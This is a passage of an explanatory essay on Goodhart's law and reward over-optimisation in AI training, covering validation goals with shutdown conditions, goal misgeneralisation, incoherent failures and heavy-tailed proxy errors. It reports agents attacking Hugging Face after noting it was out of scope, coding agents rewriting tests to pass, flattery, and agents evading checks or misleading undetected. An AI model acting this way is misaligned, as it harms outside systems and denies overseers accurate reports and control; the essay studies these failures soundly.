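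The 10,000-parameter model does well with zero training error because many curves fit the training data exactly and training happens to favour a good one. Its success seems to contradict the claim that strong optimisation breaks any fixed proxy, but a reward may have only one maximum. In the earlier example of a budget split between two goods, only one allocation maximises the proxy, and it spends nothing on the second good. A more capable optimiser would only be more likely to find that allocation.

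Sohl-Dickstein also has doubts about adding capacity. It works surprisingly well in machine learning and is the easiest option, but he calls it "a terrible idea" to fix institutions by making them better at pursuing misaligned goals. He adds in a footnote that this remedy "may offer no comfort" with a sufficiently strong AI, because the laws of physics might limit its capability instead of model size or training data. He writes that the strong version of Goodhart's law underlies most of his fears about AI, because AI will make almost every task more efficient very quickly and people will have to handle a great many side effects at once.

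### Narrower tasks and metrics

Researchers who train language models also often describe over-optimisation as overfitting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) discusses it as a case of reward models overfitting, and recommends estimating how uncertain the reward model is, often by training several and comparing their scores. Some remedies of this type raise true reward in experiments, including one in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that periodically resets the reference policy during training.

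In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) applies the comparison with overfitting to recent cases in which agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems. He blames "distorted intelligence" and sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. Reinforcement learning trains models to score highly on user approval, engagement, simple task completion and benchmarks. For each new speciality, such as coding or legal work, developers adjust the weights of the whole model. Acemoglu suspects that the model then reaches its high score through a type of overfitting that distorts its behaviour elsewhere unpredictably, though he admits that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

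Acemoglu's main example is a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by OpenAI's agents. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning log that attacking external infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but carried on because the task was otherwise impossible and their "peers" were doing it. In the Norwegian version of the column, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor* (2026), he compares AI to a car with faulty steering and brakes, and rejects the common picture of a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains.

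The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that this combination is the traditional concern of AI safety. He also objects to confining models, because doing so would discourage experimentation and leave what remained in the hands of a few. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with flawed people.

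The Hugging Face log does not fit the overfitting diagnosis very well. An overfitted model fails on unfamiliar cases because it has learned the wrong pattern, but these agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and carried it out competently. Their behaviour looks more like the result of excessive reward for completing the task than of a failure to learn the rules. Acemoglu's remedy could still help, since an agent with no access to outside systems cannot attack them. But a narrow domain is not enough if the metric is poor. When OpenAI trained a system to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the boat drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.

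### A validation set for plans

Early stopping and model selection both depend on validation data, and an agent that makes plans does not obviously have any. A goal such as bringing someone coffee is a single instruction, so the designer has no large set of examples from which to hold some back. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, another LessWrong post, suggests describing the goal in many redundant ways. The agent plans with some of the descriptions, called the target goal, and the designer checks the plan against the rest, called the validation goal.

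For the coffee, the target goal might be a hot cup on the user's desk in five minutes. The validation goal might include using the kitchen kettle, making no loud noise, keeping the building's energy use normal and leaving the number of people in the house unchanged. A plan that meets these conditions without the agent having optimised for them is more likely to be what the user meant. Otherwise, the designer has to rework the target goal. The post's harder example is copying a strawberry down to its cells. The agent could plan for the right appearance and chemical composition, while the designer reserves for validation the number and types of cells, a ban on self-copying machines and a list of quantities outside the room that should not change.

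The post acknowledges two weaknesses. A designer who reworks the goal until some plan passes is in effect training on the validation goal, and an agent that knows about the check will try to get around it.

To deal with the second weakness, the post proposes a conditional goal: pursue the target goal if it is correctly specified, and otherwise shut down. The agent tests the condition by working out which plan it would make if it cared only about the target goal, then checking that plan against the validation goal. The designer has to build the agent to treat the result as something it cannot influence, like a fact about the past. As a backup, the designer assigns shutdown a higher value than success, so that an agent that does manipulate the test will do so in favour of shutting down.

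This works only if the agent can simulate a planner that does not know about the check. One commenter also argued that the agent would have a motive to interfere with the check. A useful agent must prefer some plans to others, so if its preferences are complete and consistent, it cannot be indifferent between shutdown and every plan. It could then gain by changing the chance that a particular plan passes. The post's author replied that the agent needs an accurate result to know which goal to pursue, much as a patient needs an accurate medical test.

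Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the more practical objection that a check based on what designers expect would also block some of the unexpected solutions that people want capable agents to find. He did not object to conditions that only restate what the designer wants, provided that a shutdown leads someone to fix the goal. An image classifier raises none of these problems because it does not know about its validation test or plan how to pass it.

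### What held-out data can expose

Even when a system cannot interfere with a test, the test may measure the wrong thing. Write S for a policy's average proxy score on its training prompts, P for its average proxy score on all the prompts it might receive, and V for the average true value of its answers to all those prompts. Then

S − V = (S − P) + (P − V)

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, and the second is the average misspecification error. Scoring the policy's answers to new prompts with the same reward model gives an estimate of P, which we can use to estimate the first bracket but not the second. If a policy scores 8.1 on its training prompts and 8.0 on new ones, it has hardly overfitted. The true value of its answers could still be 5, and scoring its answers to a million more prompts with the same reward model would not reveal this.

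A reward model can pass a held-out test and still fail later. It may accurately predict labellers' choices on comparisons it has never seen, but those comparisons involve answers from before optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) asks what guarantee remains once developers optimise against a reward model that fits the observed preferences well. Optimisation changes which answers the policy gives, and can move it towards answers the reward model scores wrongly.

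Developers therefore need new information about true value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises them to evaluate the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, however high its reward-model score. Each kind of check has its own blind spot:

| Check on the optimised policy | What it can expose | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, scored by the same reward model | Overfitting to the training prompts | The reward model's mistakes |
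| New prompts, judged by new labellers | Answers that the reward model overrates compared with labellers | Flaws that labellers overlook or like |
| Expert investigation and later outcomes | Some of the flaws that labellers overlook or like | Harm that nobody looks for, or that appears too late |

Users' judgements did not catch the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, because users preferred that version.

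Early stopping has the same limitation, because it depends on the validation score that triggers it. If developers monitor only the reward model's score on new prompts, that score may keep rising past the turning point and never trigger a stop. Fresh human judgements at regular intervals would be a better signal, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Formal stopping rules are designed to work without such a signal by assuming a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

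### Which pattern a model learns first

Even with a perfect validation score, early stopping would help only if training taught the model something good before it taught it something bad. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, doubts that it would. He describes a type of AI that nobody has built yet, which would learn the way he thinks brains do. One algorithm would learn how the world works, while another shaped the system's desires to match a reward function. The longer the second algorithm ran, the more closely the desires would match the reward, including its mistakes, so stopping it in time sounds like the textbook cure for overfitting.

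Early stopping works in the textbook case because the real pattern in the data is simple, so the model learns it before fitting the more complicated noise. For early stopping to work on desires, what the designers want would have to be simpler than nearby alternatives that also earn reward. Byrnes compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both rules require a system to model what another person believes, but the second is more directly connected to something the system can observe, which is people's annoyance when they catch it. Byrnes is "pretty sure" that the system would learn the second rule first. Training would then have gone wrong from the first update, and stopping earlier would not help.

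Such a system could even appear to improve. As long as people can easily catch it misleading them, the wrong rule makes it mislead them less, so true value rises with the reward. The wrong rule produces different behaviour from the right one only when the system finds a way to mislead people without their noticing, and a validation score based on their reactions would not fall at that point.

Byrnes does not extend his objection to the KL penalty used in training with human feedback, which keeps a model's behaviour within the range where its reward model is reliable. He considers this a separate matter from the model's motivations. He rules out the penalty for the systems he has in mind because they will need to act in new ways. He is more interested in stopping updates selectively. People, in his account, learn compassion when others are physically present and do not unlearn it when others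 are absent. But stopping updates is also risky, because it might leave a system with a vague desire for something like "human flourishing" that it extends badly to unfamiliar situations.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) is more hopeful that the wanted pattern is the simpler one. A model that learns to predict a lot of data about the world may form a simple concept of what people value, because that helps predict what they do. When developers later train the model on imperfect feedback, it can draw on that concept. A detailed model of how people produced the feedback, mistakes included, would fit the feedback better but is more complicated. With some regularisation, such as added noise, training might settle on the simpler concept. Wentworth gave this only about a 10% chance of producing aligned AI if development continued as it was going, though he thought it more promising than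 many elaborate proposals.

Current language models resemble Wentworth's starting point more than Byrnes's. They learn from a huge amount of human writing before reward training begins, so they probably already have concepts of honesty and of getting caught. Which concept the reward strengthens therefore matters more than which one a model would learn first from reward alone. But the same writing teaches a model what people say about their values and what they tend to approve of. People's ratings may match those concepts better than they match the values themselves.

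Byrnes's argument about the order of learning rests on reasoning about a hypothetical system, and Wentworth's on a conjecture about how models represent the world. The success of regularisation in image classification does not show that it would prevent over-optimisation, because the unwanted pattern in image classification is mostly random noise, whereas a grader's habits are regular and a model can learn them.

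More data could therefore make this problem worse, although it usually reduces overfitting. Suppose training favours the pattern that gives the shortest total description of the pattern and the data together. Suppose also that a model of the graders takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a model of what people value, but saves 0.01 bits on each rating. With 10,000 ratings it saves only 100 bits, so training favours the model of what people value. At 100,000 ratings the two totals are equal, and every further rating from the same graders favours the model of the graders.

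## The case that Goodhart's law is the wrong model of AI risk

In both accounts, whether optimisation breaks every proxy or merely overfits it, the trouble starts with errors in the reward. Some researchers think the danger comes from other sources. A model may never pursue the flawed reward it was trained on, and it may learn the wrong goal even if the reward is correct. A very capable model may also fail without pursuing any goal consistently.

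### Turner's argument that reward only shapes a model

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand what reward does during training. The essay covers policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust a network so that it repeats highly rewarded actions more often in similar situations. The training algorithm uses reward to change the network, but the network itself does not necessarily represent reward or have it as a goal.

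In Turner's example, an agent puts rubbish in a bin and a person presses a reward button. When the reward arrives, the network is processing images of rubbish and planning how to move it, so training strengthens those computations. If the agent later learns that pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor, Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because it has learned to care about clearing rubbish. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. He expects trained agents to care a little about reward, but mainly about other things.

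One objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly care about it.

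In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue it carves. On this view, a proxy reward with errors could still produce good values, as long as the errors do not reinforce bad ones.

Turner addresses Goodhart's law directly in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, where he imagines two children. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about his mother's judgement that he is working hard, so he would happily fool her. To get any work out of him, she would have to judge every plan he could think of correctly. The child who cares about working hard doesn't need such a judge. He will sometimes misjudge which plan is best, but he has no reason to look for plans that trick him, because he would get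 less work done if they did.

Turner accepts that an agent built to maximise a grader's score would exploit the grader. He is 95% confident that any written objective has inputs that score highly for irrelevant reasons. So he agrees with the Midas argument about machines that maximise a fixed objective, but denies that training has to produce such a machine.

The example of the two children concerns an agent's own planning, but training also reinforces any behaviour that the reward overrates. Suppose a coding agent writes an honest solution 999 times in 1,000, and these solutions pass the tests 60% of the time. Once in 1,000 attempts it rewrites the tests so that they always pass. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies the probability of each behaviour by e raised to the power of its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The odds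 of rewriting the tests therefore grow by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, each round. After 18 rounds the agent rewrites the tests more than half the time.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent wants reward. The agent might have learned only that rewriting tests is how to finish a job. Best-of-n is another example, since it doesn't change the model's values but can still select answers that the proxy overrates.

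Turner's one available reply is that an agent that never tries to rewrite the tests never earns reward for doing so, and training therefore cannot reinforce the behaviour. He relies on this when he advises developers to keep the reward button away from an agent until it can predict what pressing the button would do to it. But developers can't easily keep an agent away from a flaw in a reward model when they don't know where the flaw is.

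The argument also depends on the type of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One of Gwern's examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that plans its moves by searching ahead. Language models are also a problem for the argument, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since dropped an argument that assumed otherwise. He now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously. Researchers ran tests of reward-seeking in 2025 and 2026 that bear on this prediction.

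### Belrose and Pope's argument that AI is easy to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic still. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which Byrnes quotes at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their main argument is that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, whereas parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, calculates how to adjust each parameter to improve the model's score. Belrose and Pope argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill people, training would repurpose the circuitry behind the plot for something that improved performance. Developers also control what the model sees and can repeat an experiment many times by resetting its memory.

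Belrose argues that people turn out reasonably well with very crude proxies. The brain's innate reward signals must be simple enough to encode in the genome, and they are easy to trick, yet they reliably give people empathy for their friends and an instinct to look after their children. Developers already train models on learned rewards far too detailed to fit in a genome. A proxy that would fail if someone maximised it without limit might therefore still instil good values during training.

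Byrnes replies that a reward model captures what adults approve of, not the innate drives that helped make them kind. Nobody yet knows how to write those drives down. He also thinks the essay applies only to AI trained much like current language models. An AI that kept learning as it worked would no longer be quite the system its developers had tested. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose denies that the argument depends on language models and suggests including continued learning in the experiments.

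*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also objects that having a network's parameters is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. Pope answered that gradient descent gives developers better control even if they have no idea how the network works.

Pope is right about gradient descent, but the way it works is also why his argument doesn't refute Goodhart's law. Training removes a murderous plot if the plot lowers the score or takes up capacity that could raise it. It strengthens flattery just as efficiently when users reward flattery, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update. Precise control over the parameters produces a model that scores well, but whether developers get the model they wanted still depends on how well the score measures what they want.

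Belrose and Pope extend their argument to superhuman AI by proposing that each generation of controllable systems help control the next. One commenter on Byrnes's post agreed that this would work if each generation could properly align its successor, but thought it would not be enough merely to keep the successor from causing a catastrophe. The new systems might cooperate only until they were doing work that people found extremely hard to check.

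### CoinRun and the wrong goal from a correct reward

*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even with a perfect reward, unlike over-optimisation, which requires a flawed one. A model learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training, then competently pursues the wrong goal in situations where the two differ.

In the classic example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agents could still get past the obstacles, but they often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

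Langosco and colleagues found that this happened less often when they placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to later find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained only on levels with the coin at the right, then continued to learn without a reward signal on levels with the coin elsewhere. It generalised correctly.

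The reward in CoinRun is correctly specified. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin, on both the training and test levels, so it scores zero if it runs past the coin. There is also no turning point after which more reward means fewer coins, because on the training levels every increase in reward is an increase in coins collected. Stopping training earlier would produce a clumsier agent, and its training would still have given it no reason to prefer the coin to the wall.

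Ordinary overfitting does not explain the failure either. The standard agent in the 2023 experiment trained on 100,000 levels. If the coin is at the right in all of them, the agent cannot learn the difference between "get the coin" and "go right" from another 100,000 of the same kind. Turner's example of the red object has the same ambiguity, but here the outcome was bad.

More varied training data is a known remedy, and it worked in CoinRun, but the researchers knew which feature to vary. A language model's training may contain many features that always accompany reward, and developers are unlikely to think of them all.

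People who worry about strong optimisation reply that "go right" is itself a proxy. The agent acquired it in training rather than from the designers, but it could fail in the same way. A far more capable agent with such a goal might sacrifice everything the goal leaves out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Misgeneralisation would then explain where the bad objective came from, and Goodhart's law would explain why pursuing it did so much damage. The CoinRun agents illustrate only the misgeneralisation, because the link between the coin and the wall broke when researchers moved the coin, not as a result of the agents' own optimisation.

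### Capable models that fail incoherently

An agent that always runs to the right is consistent even when it fails. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether more capable models will also fail consistently. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, compared Goodhart's law to overfitting in an earlier essay.

They usually give a model the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

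error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For programming tasks, the result of each attempt is a list of which tests the code passed. Suppose there are ten tests and two agents that each fail 20% of them on average. One agent always fails the same two tests, so its error of 0.2 is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The other fails each test at random 20% of the time. Its average result on every test is 0.8, which gives a squared bias of 0.2² = 0.04 and a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8.

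Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions designed to reveal risky attitudes. Across these tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

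The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. In a synthetic experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that minimises a function step by step. Making the networks larger reduced bias (systematic error) much faster than variance (inconsistent error).

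Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging E separate answers divides the variance by E, but an agent in the real world often can't undo an action and try again.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If squared bias falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though total error has fallen by three quarters. A high value is also a poor guide to how dangerous a single failure would be. If each run either succeeds or fails and a model fails one run in ten, its squared bias is 0.01, its variance is 0.09 and its error-incoherence is 90%. These figures are the same whether the failed run is a confused mistake or a competent attack.

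The more important limitation for Goodhart's law is that the measure counts only errors that the chosen target exposes. In the programming tasks the target is to pass every test, so an agent that rewrote the tests would appear to make no error. Hägele and colleagues recognise the general problem and split bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate where an objective is badly specified, as capable models eliminate the other errors. They conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals matters relatively more. Their results therefore count against the picture of an AI that relentlessly pursues a goal of its own, but leave over-optimisation as a serious concern.

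### An experiment that would separate the three views

The most informative experiment would be to correct the reward and retrain the model, changing nothing else. If over-optimisation caused a harmful behaviour, most of it should disappear. If the cause was a goal that generalised badly, or plain incoherence, the behaviour should remain. CoinRun is a small example of behaviour that would remain, because its reward was correct from the start. By contrast, an agent that rewrites its tests should stop doing so when retrained with a checker it cannot tamper with, because the habit would no longer be rewarded.

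This would not settle whether every fixed proxy breaks or the remedies for overfitting are enough, since both sides blame the reward's errors. To settle that, researchers would have to keep the flawed reward and optimise it much harder with those remedies in place.

| Experiment | Strong optimisation breaks any proxy | Over-optimisation is overfitting | Goodhart's law is the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
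| Correct the reward and retrain | Most of the harm disappears | Most of the harm disappears | Most of the harm remains |
| Keep the flawed reward and optimise harder, with the standard remedies | Harm eventually grows | Harm stays limited | Harm depends mainly on other things, such as how varied the training was |

If a model still caused harm once its reward was right, repeating the same task many times would help identify the cause. A model with a stable wrong goal should keep reaching a similar outcome, perhaps by different routes, while an incoherent model should not. Testing Turner's claim requires a separate experiment that forces a model to choose between finishing a task and collecting the reward.

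Researchers can fully correct a reward only where they define true value themselves, as in a game or an experiment with a gold reward. For a deployed language model, they can repair only the flaws they have found. If the harm continued after those repairs, Goodhart's law might be the wrong model, or the researchers might have missed a flaw.

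## How the proxy's error decides whether optimisation helps or harms

How much harm a missed flaw does depends on how large its errors are and which outputs they affect. For a single output, write

U = V + X

where U is the proxy's score, V is the true value and X is the misspecification error. The usual way to study this model is to treat optimisation as selection: keep only the outputs that score above some cutoff, raise the cutoff, and follow the average V of the outputs that remain. Best-of-n works much like this. Reinforcement learning also changes how the policy produces its outputs, so the results carry over to it less exactly.

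### Normal errors

Suppose V has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and X is an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance s². By the formula for regressional Goodhart, an output that scores u is worth u/(1 + s²) on average. This is because an output with value v scores u when its error is u − v, and the probability density of that combination is proportional to exp(−v²/2 − (u − v)²/(2s²)), which is largest when v = u/(1 + s²). For normal distributions, this most likely value is also the average.

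With s = 1, the best of 1,000 draws scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3, whereas selecting on V directly would yield about 3.2. The best of a million draws scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which uses the same model for AI benchmark scores, adds that the best score among N draws grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N). The genuine part of the gain and the part that comes from error both grow without limit, so more optimisation always helps, though ever more slowly.

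### The optimiser's curse and its correction

The gap between 4.6 and 2.3 is an example of the optimiser's curse, which *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described for business decisions. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With 30 options, it will average about 2. The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of the original figures, but this pattern held. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the problem is the over-optimistic forecast, not the choice itself.

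The remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge before choosing. Suppose a model's answers are worth 45 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Answer A gets a score of 50 from a grader whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and answer B gets 60 from a grader whose errors have a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule moves both scores towards 45, but B's much further because its grader is less reliable. The corrected values are 49.8 for A and 48 for B, so A is the better choice.

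If all the scores are equally reliable, the correction shrinks them in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. In the best-of-1,000 example, developers would learn that the winning answer is worth about 2.3 instead of 4.6, but they would still pick it.

lukeprog's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* introduced many AI safety researchers to this correction, and some forum writers now regard this version of Goodhart's law as a solved problem. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) quotes Stuart Armstrong's view that if people account properly for all their uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". Demski had earlier claimed that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, but the post withdraws that claim, because the correction assumes that the prior is right.

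Suppose developers believe that X is normal with variance 1, as before. In fact, one output in 1,000 also exploits a flaw in the reward model that adds 10 points to its score, regardless of its true value. The developers draw n outputs, keep the one with the highest score, and halve that score to estimate the output's true value.

| Outputs drawn | Average top score | Developers' estimate of its value | Its actual average value |
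|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 2.3 |

With 3,000 draws, there is a 95% chance that at least one output exploits the flaw, and such an output is nearly always the one selected. The developers then expect a value of 5.4 and get 0.6. With a million draws, about 1,000 outputs exploit the flaw, so selection favours the better ones among them and true value recovers.

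Developers who knew about the flaw could correct for it by treating a score of 10 as a probable exploit and preferring an output that scored 4. But if they examined 500 ordinary outputs, they would have a 61% chance of finding no exploits. Demski similarly argues that an agent can learn to correct errors it has seen often, but not errors at extreme values it has rarely seen. *AISC team report* adds that the best-looking actions usually lie where designers have little data about true value, so the agent has to rely heavily on its prior.

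An agent can also spread its belief over several possible goals, but this does not guarantee caution. Suppose it gives 40% weight to the true goal and 30% to each of two wrong ones. A plan that loses 10 points on the true goal and gains 8 on each of the others has an expected gain of 0.8, so the agent would carry it out. One commenter on Demski's post replied that the agent would be safer if its candidate goals included steep losses for anything essential. If the plan lost 20 points on the true goal instead of 10, the agent would reject it. Designers would still have to know which losses to penalise this steeply.

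### Heavy-tailed errors

The flaw in the example added a fixed 10 points. If errors can be arbitrarily large, the result depends on how quickly they become rarer as they grow. In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of larger values falls at least exponentially fast, while a heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often.

If value and error are both normally distributed with variance 1, an output is about 8,000 times more likely to reach a score of 6 with a value of 3 and an error of 3 than with a value of 0 and an error of 6. Extreme scores therefore tend to come from a mixture of value and error. If both instead have the heavier-tailed density exp(−√|x|), up to a constant, extreme scores tend to come mostly from one or the other. An output is then about 60 times more likely to reach a score of 100 with a value of 0 and an error of 100 than with 50 of each.

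If the error X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. Since X is independent of V, the size of the error carries no information about V. As selection gets stricter, the average V of the top scorers rises at first but eventually returns to its level before selection. This effect is called *catastrophic Goodhart*, and the paper *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a related result for training with a KL penalty.

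*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) had already proved a version of this for competition between firms. In the paper's model, half the firms have skill 1 and half have skill 0, and a firm's performance is its skill plus luck. The table applies the model to normally distributed luck with variance 1 and to Cauchy luck, which is heavy-tailed.

| Minimum performance to survive | Skilled share of survivors, normal luck | Skilled share of survivors, Cauchy luck |
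|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 53% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Denrell and colleagues show that the skilled share returns to 50% if and only if luck is *long-tailed*, a slightly narrower condition than heavy-tailed. Luck is long-tailed if luck that exceeds a very high level almost certainly exceeds that level plus one as well. An extra point of skill then makes hardly any difference to a firm's chance of survival. Exponential luck is the borderline case, in which the skilled share levels off above 50%.

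These results assume that a firm keeps the same luck throughout. If it gets new luck in each round, repeated selection keeps raising the share of skilled firms, even when luck follows a Cauchy distribution. For AI, this suggests scoring the same outputs several times with graders whose errors are independent. That would help with random errors, but graders that share a flaw would make the same mistake every time.

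When the error is independent of V, selection cannot push the average V below where it started, because a higher V never makes an output less likely to reach the cutoff. The word "catastrophic" is therefore too strong for a return to the starting level, unless that level is itself bad. If the reference policy readily helps with dangerous requests, for example, safety training that leaves it no better has failed.

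### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify cases by the correlation between U and V among the top scorers. Under the weak law, this correlation goes to zero. Under the strong law, it becomes negative, and further selection can reduce V. They study several combinations of independent value and error:

| True value | Error | Average V as selection increases |
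|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its starting level |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Rises, then falls |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Log-normal | In simulations, rises, falls and rises again |

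El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that the log-normal simulations may be unreliable.

The correlation can become negative because, with a power law, errors that must clear a higher threshold exceed it by more on average. Suppose the error's density falls as x^−3.5 and an output needs a proxy score of at least 10 to pass. An output worth 0 then needs an error of at least 10, and such errors average 16.7. An output worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and such errors average 15. Among the outputs that pass, those worth 0 therefore have an average score of 16.7, while those worth 1 average only 16.

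For some types of heavy-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how small a top fraction we can safely select using the proxy. If the proxy's overall correlation with true value is 0.9, selecting much less than the top half can backfire. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These limits do not apply to every heavy-tailed error. In one example where both value and error follow power laws, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the value's. The rule of thumb predicts harm when selecting roughly one output in 256, but harm begins only at about one in four million. Knowing the correlation is therefore not enough to locate the turning point.

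### When the error depends on the value

If the error depends on V, selection can lower the average V below its starting level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average V of the selected outputs falls without limit as the cutoff rises, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V. In their case, worse outputs have heavier-tailed errors, so the outputs most likely to pass a higher cutoff are worse.

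El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings of the algorithm, the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's satisfaction. The best setting for the user gives a satisfaction score of 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score gives only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show how a proxy that looks good on average can fail badly at its maximum.

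Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They also redefine the forms of the law, mainly by where the average V ends up:

| Form | Average V under extreme selection | Correlation of U and V among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Falls to zero |
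| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Approaches its minimum | Not part of the definition |

Under these definitions, an error that returns V to its starting level produces only the weak form, even if V falls on the way.

Majka and El-Mhamdi first let V and X be jointly normal. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of X and c for their covariance. At a high cutoff m, the average V is approximately

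m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The average V falls as the cutoff rises only if c is below −a, which means the error drops by more than one point, on average, for each extra point of true value. This can happen only if the error varies more than the value does, and Majka and El-Mhamdi assume the opposite. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average V falls by a quarter of a point for each point added to the cutoff. But the proxy would then be negatively correlated with true value from the start, so developers would have little reason to choose it. A jointly normal model therefore cannot explain a proxy that works at first and fails later.

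Their other case combines an exponential V, whose minimum is 0, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when V is smallest. Selection drives V towards 0, which is the strong form. If the chance of an error above m falls as 1/m² or 1/m³, the average V falls at the same rate. In this case a lighter tail makes V fall faster, because a very large error is then even stronger evidence of a low V.

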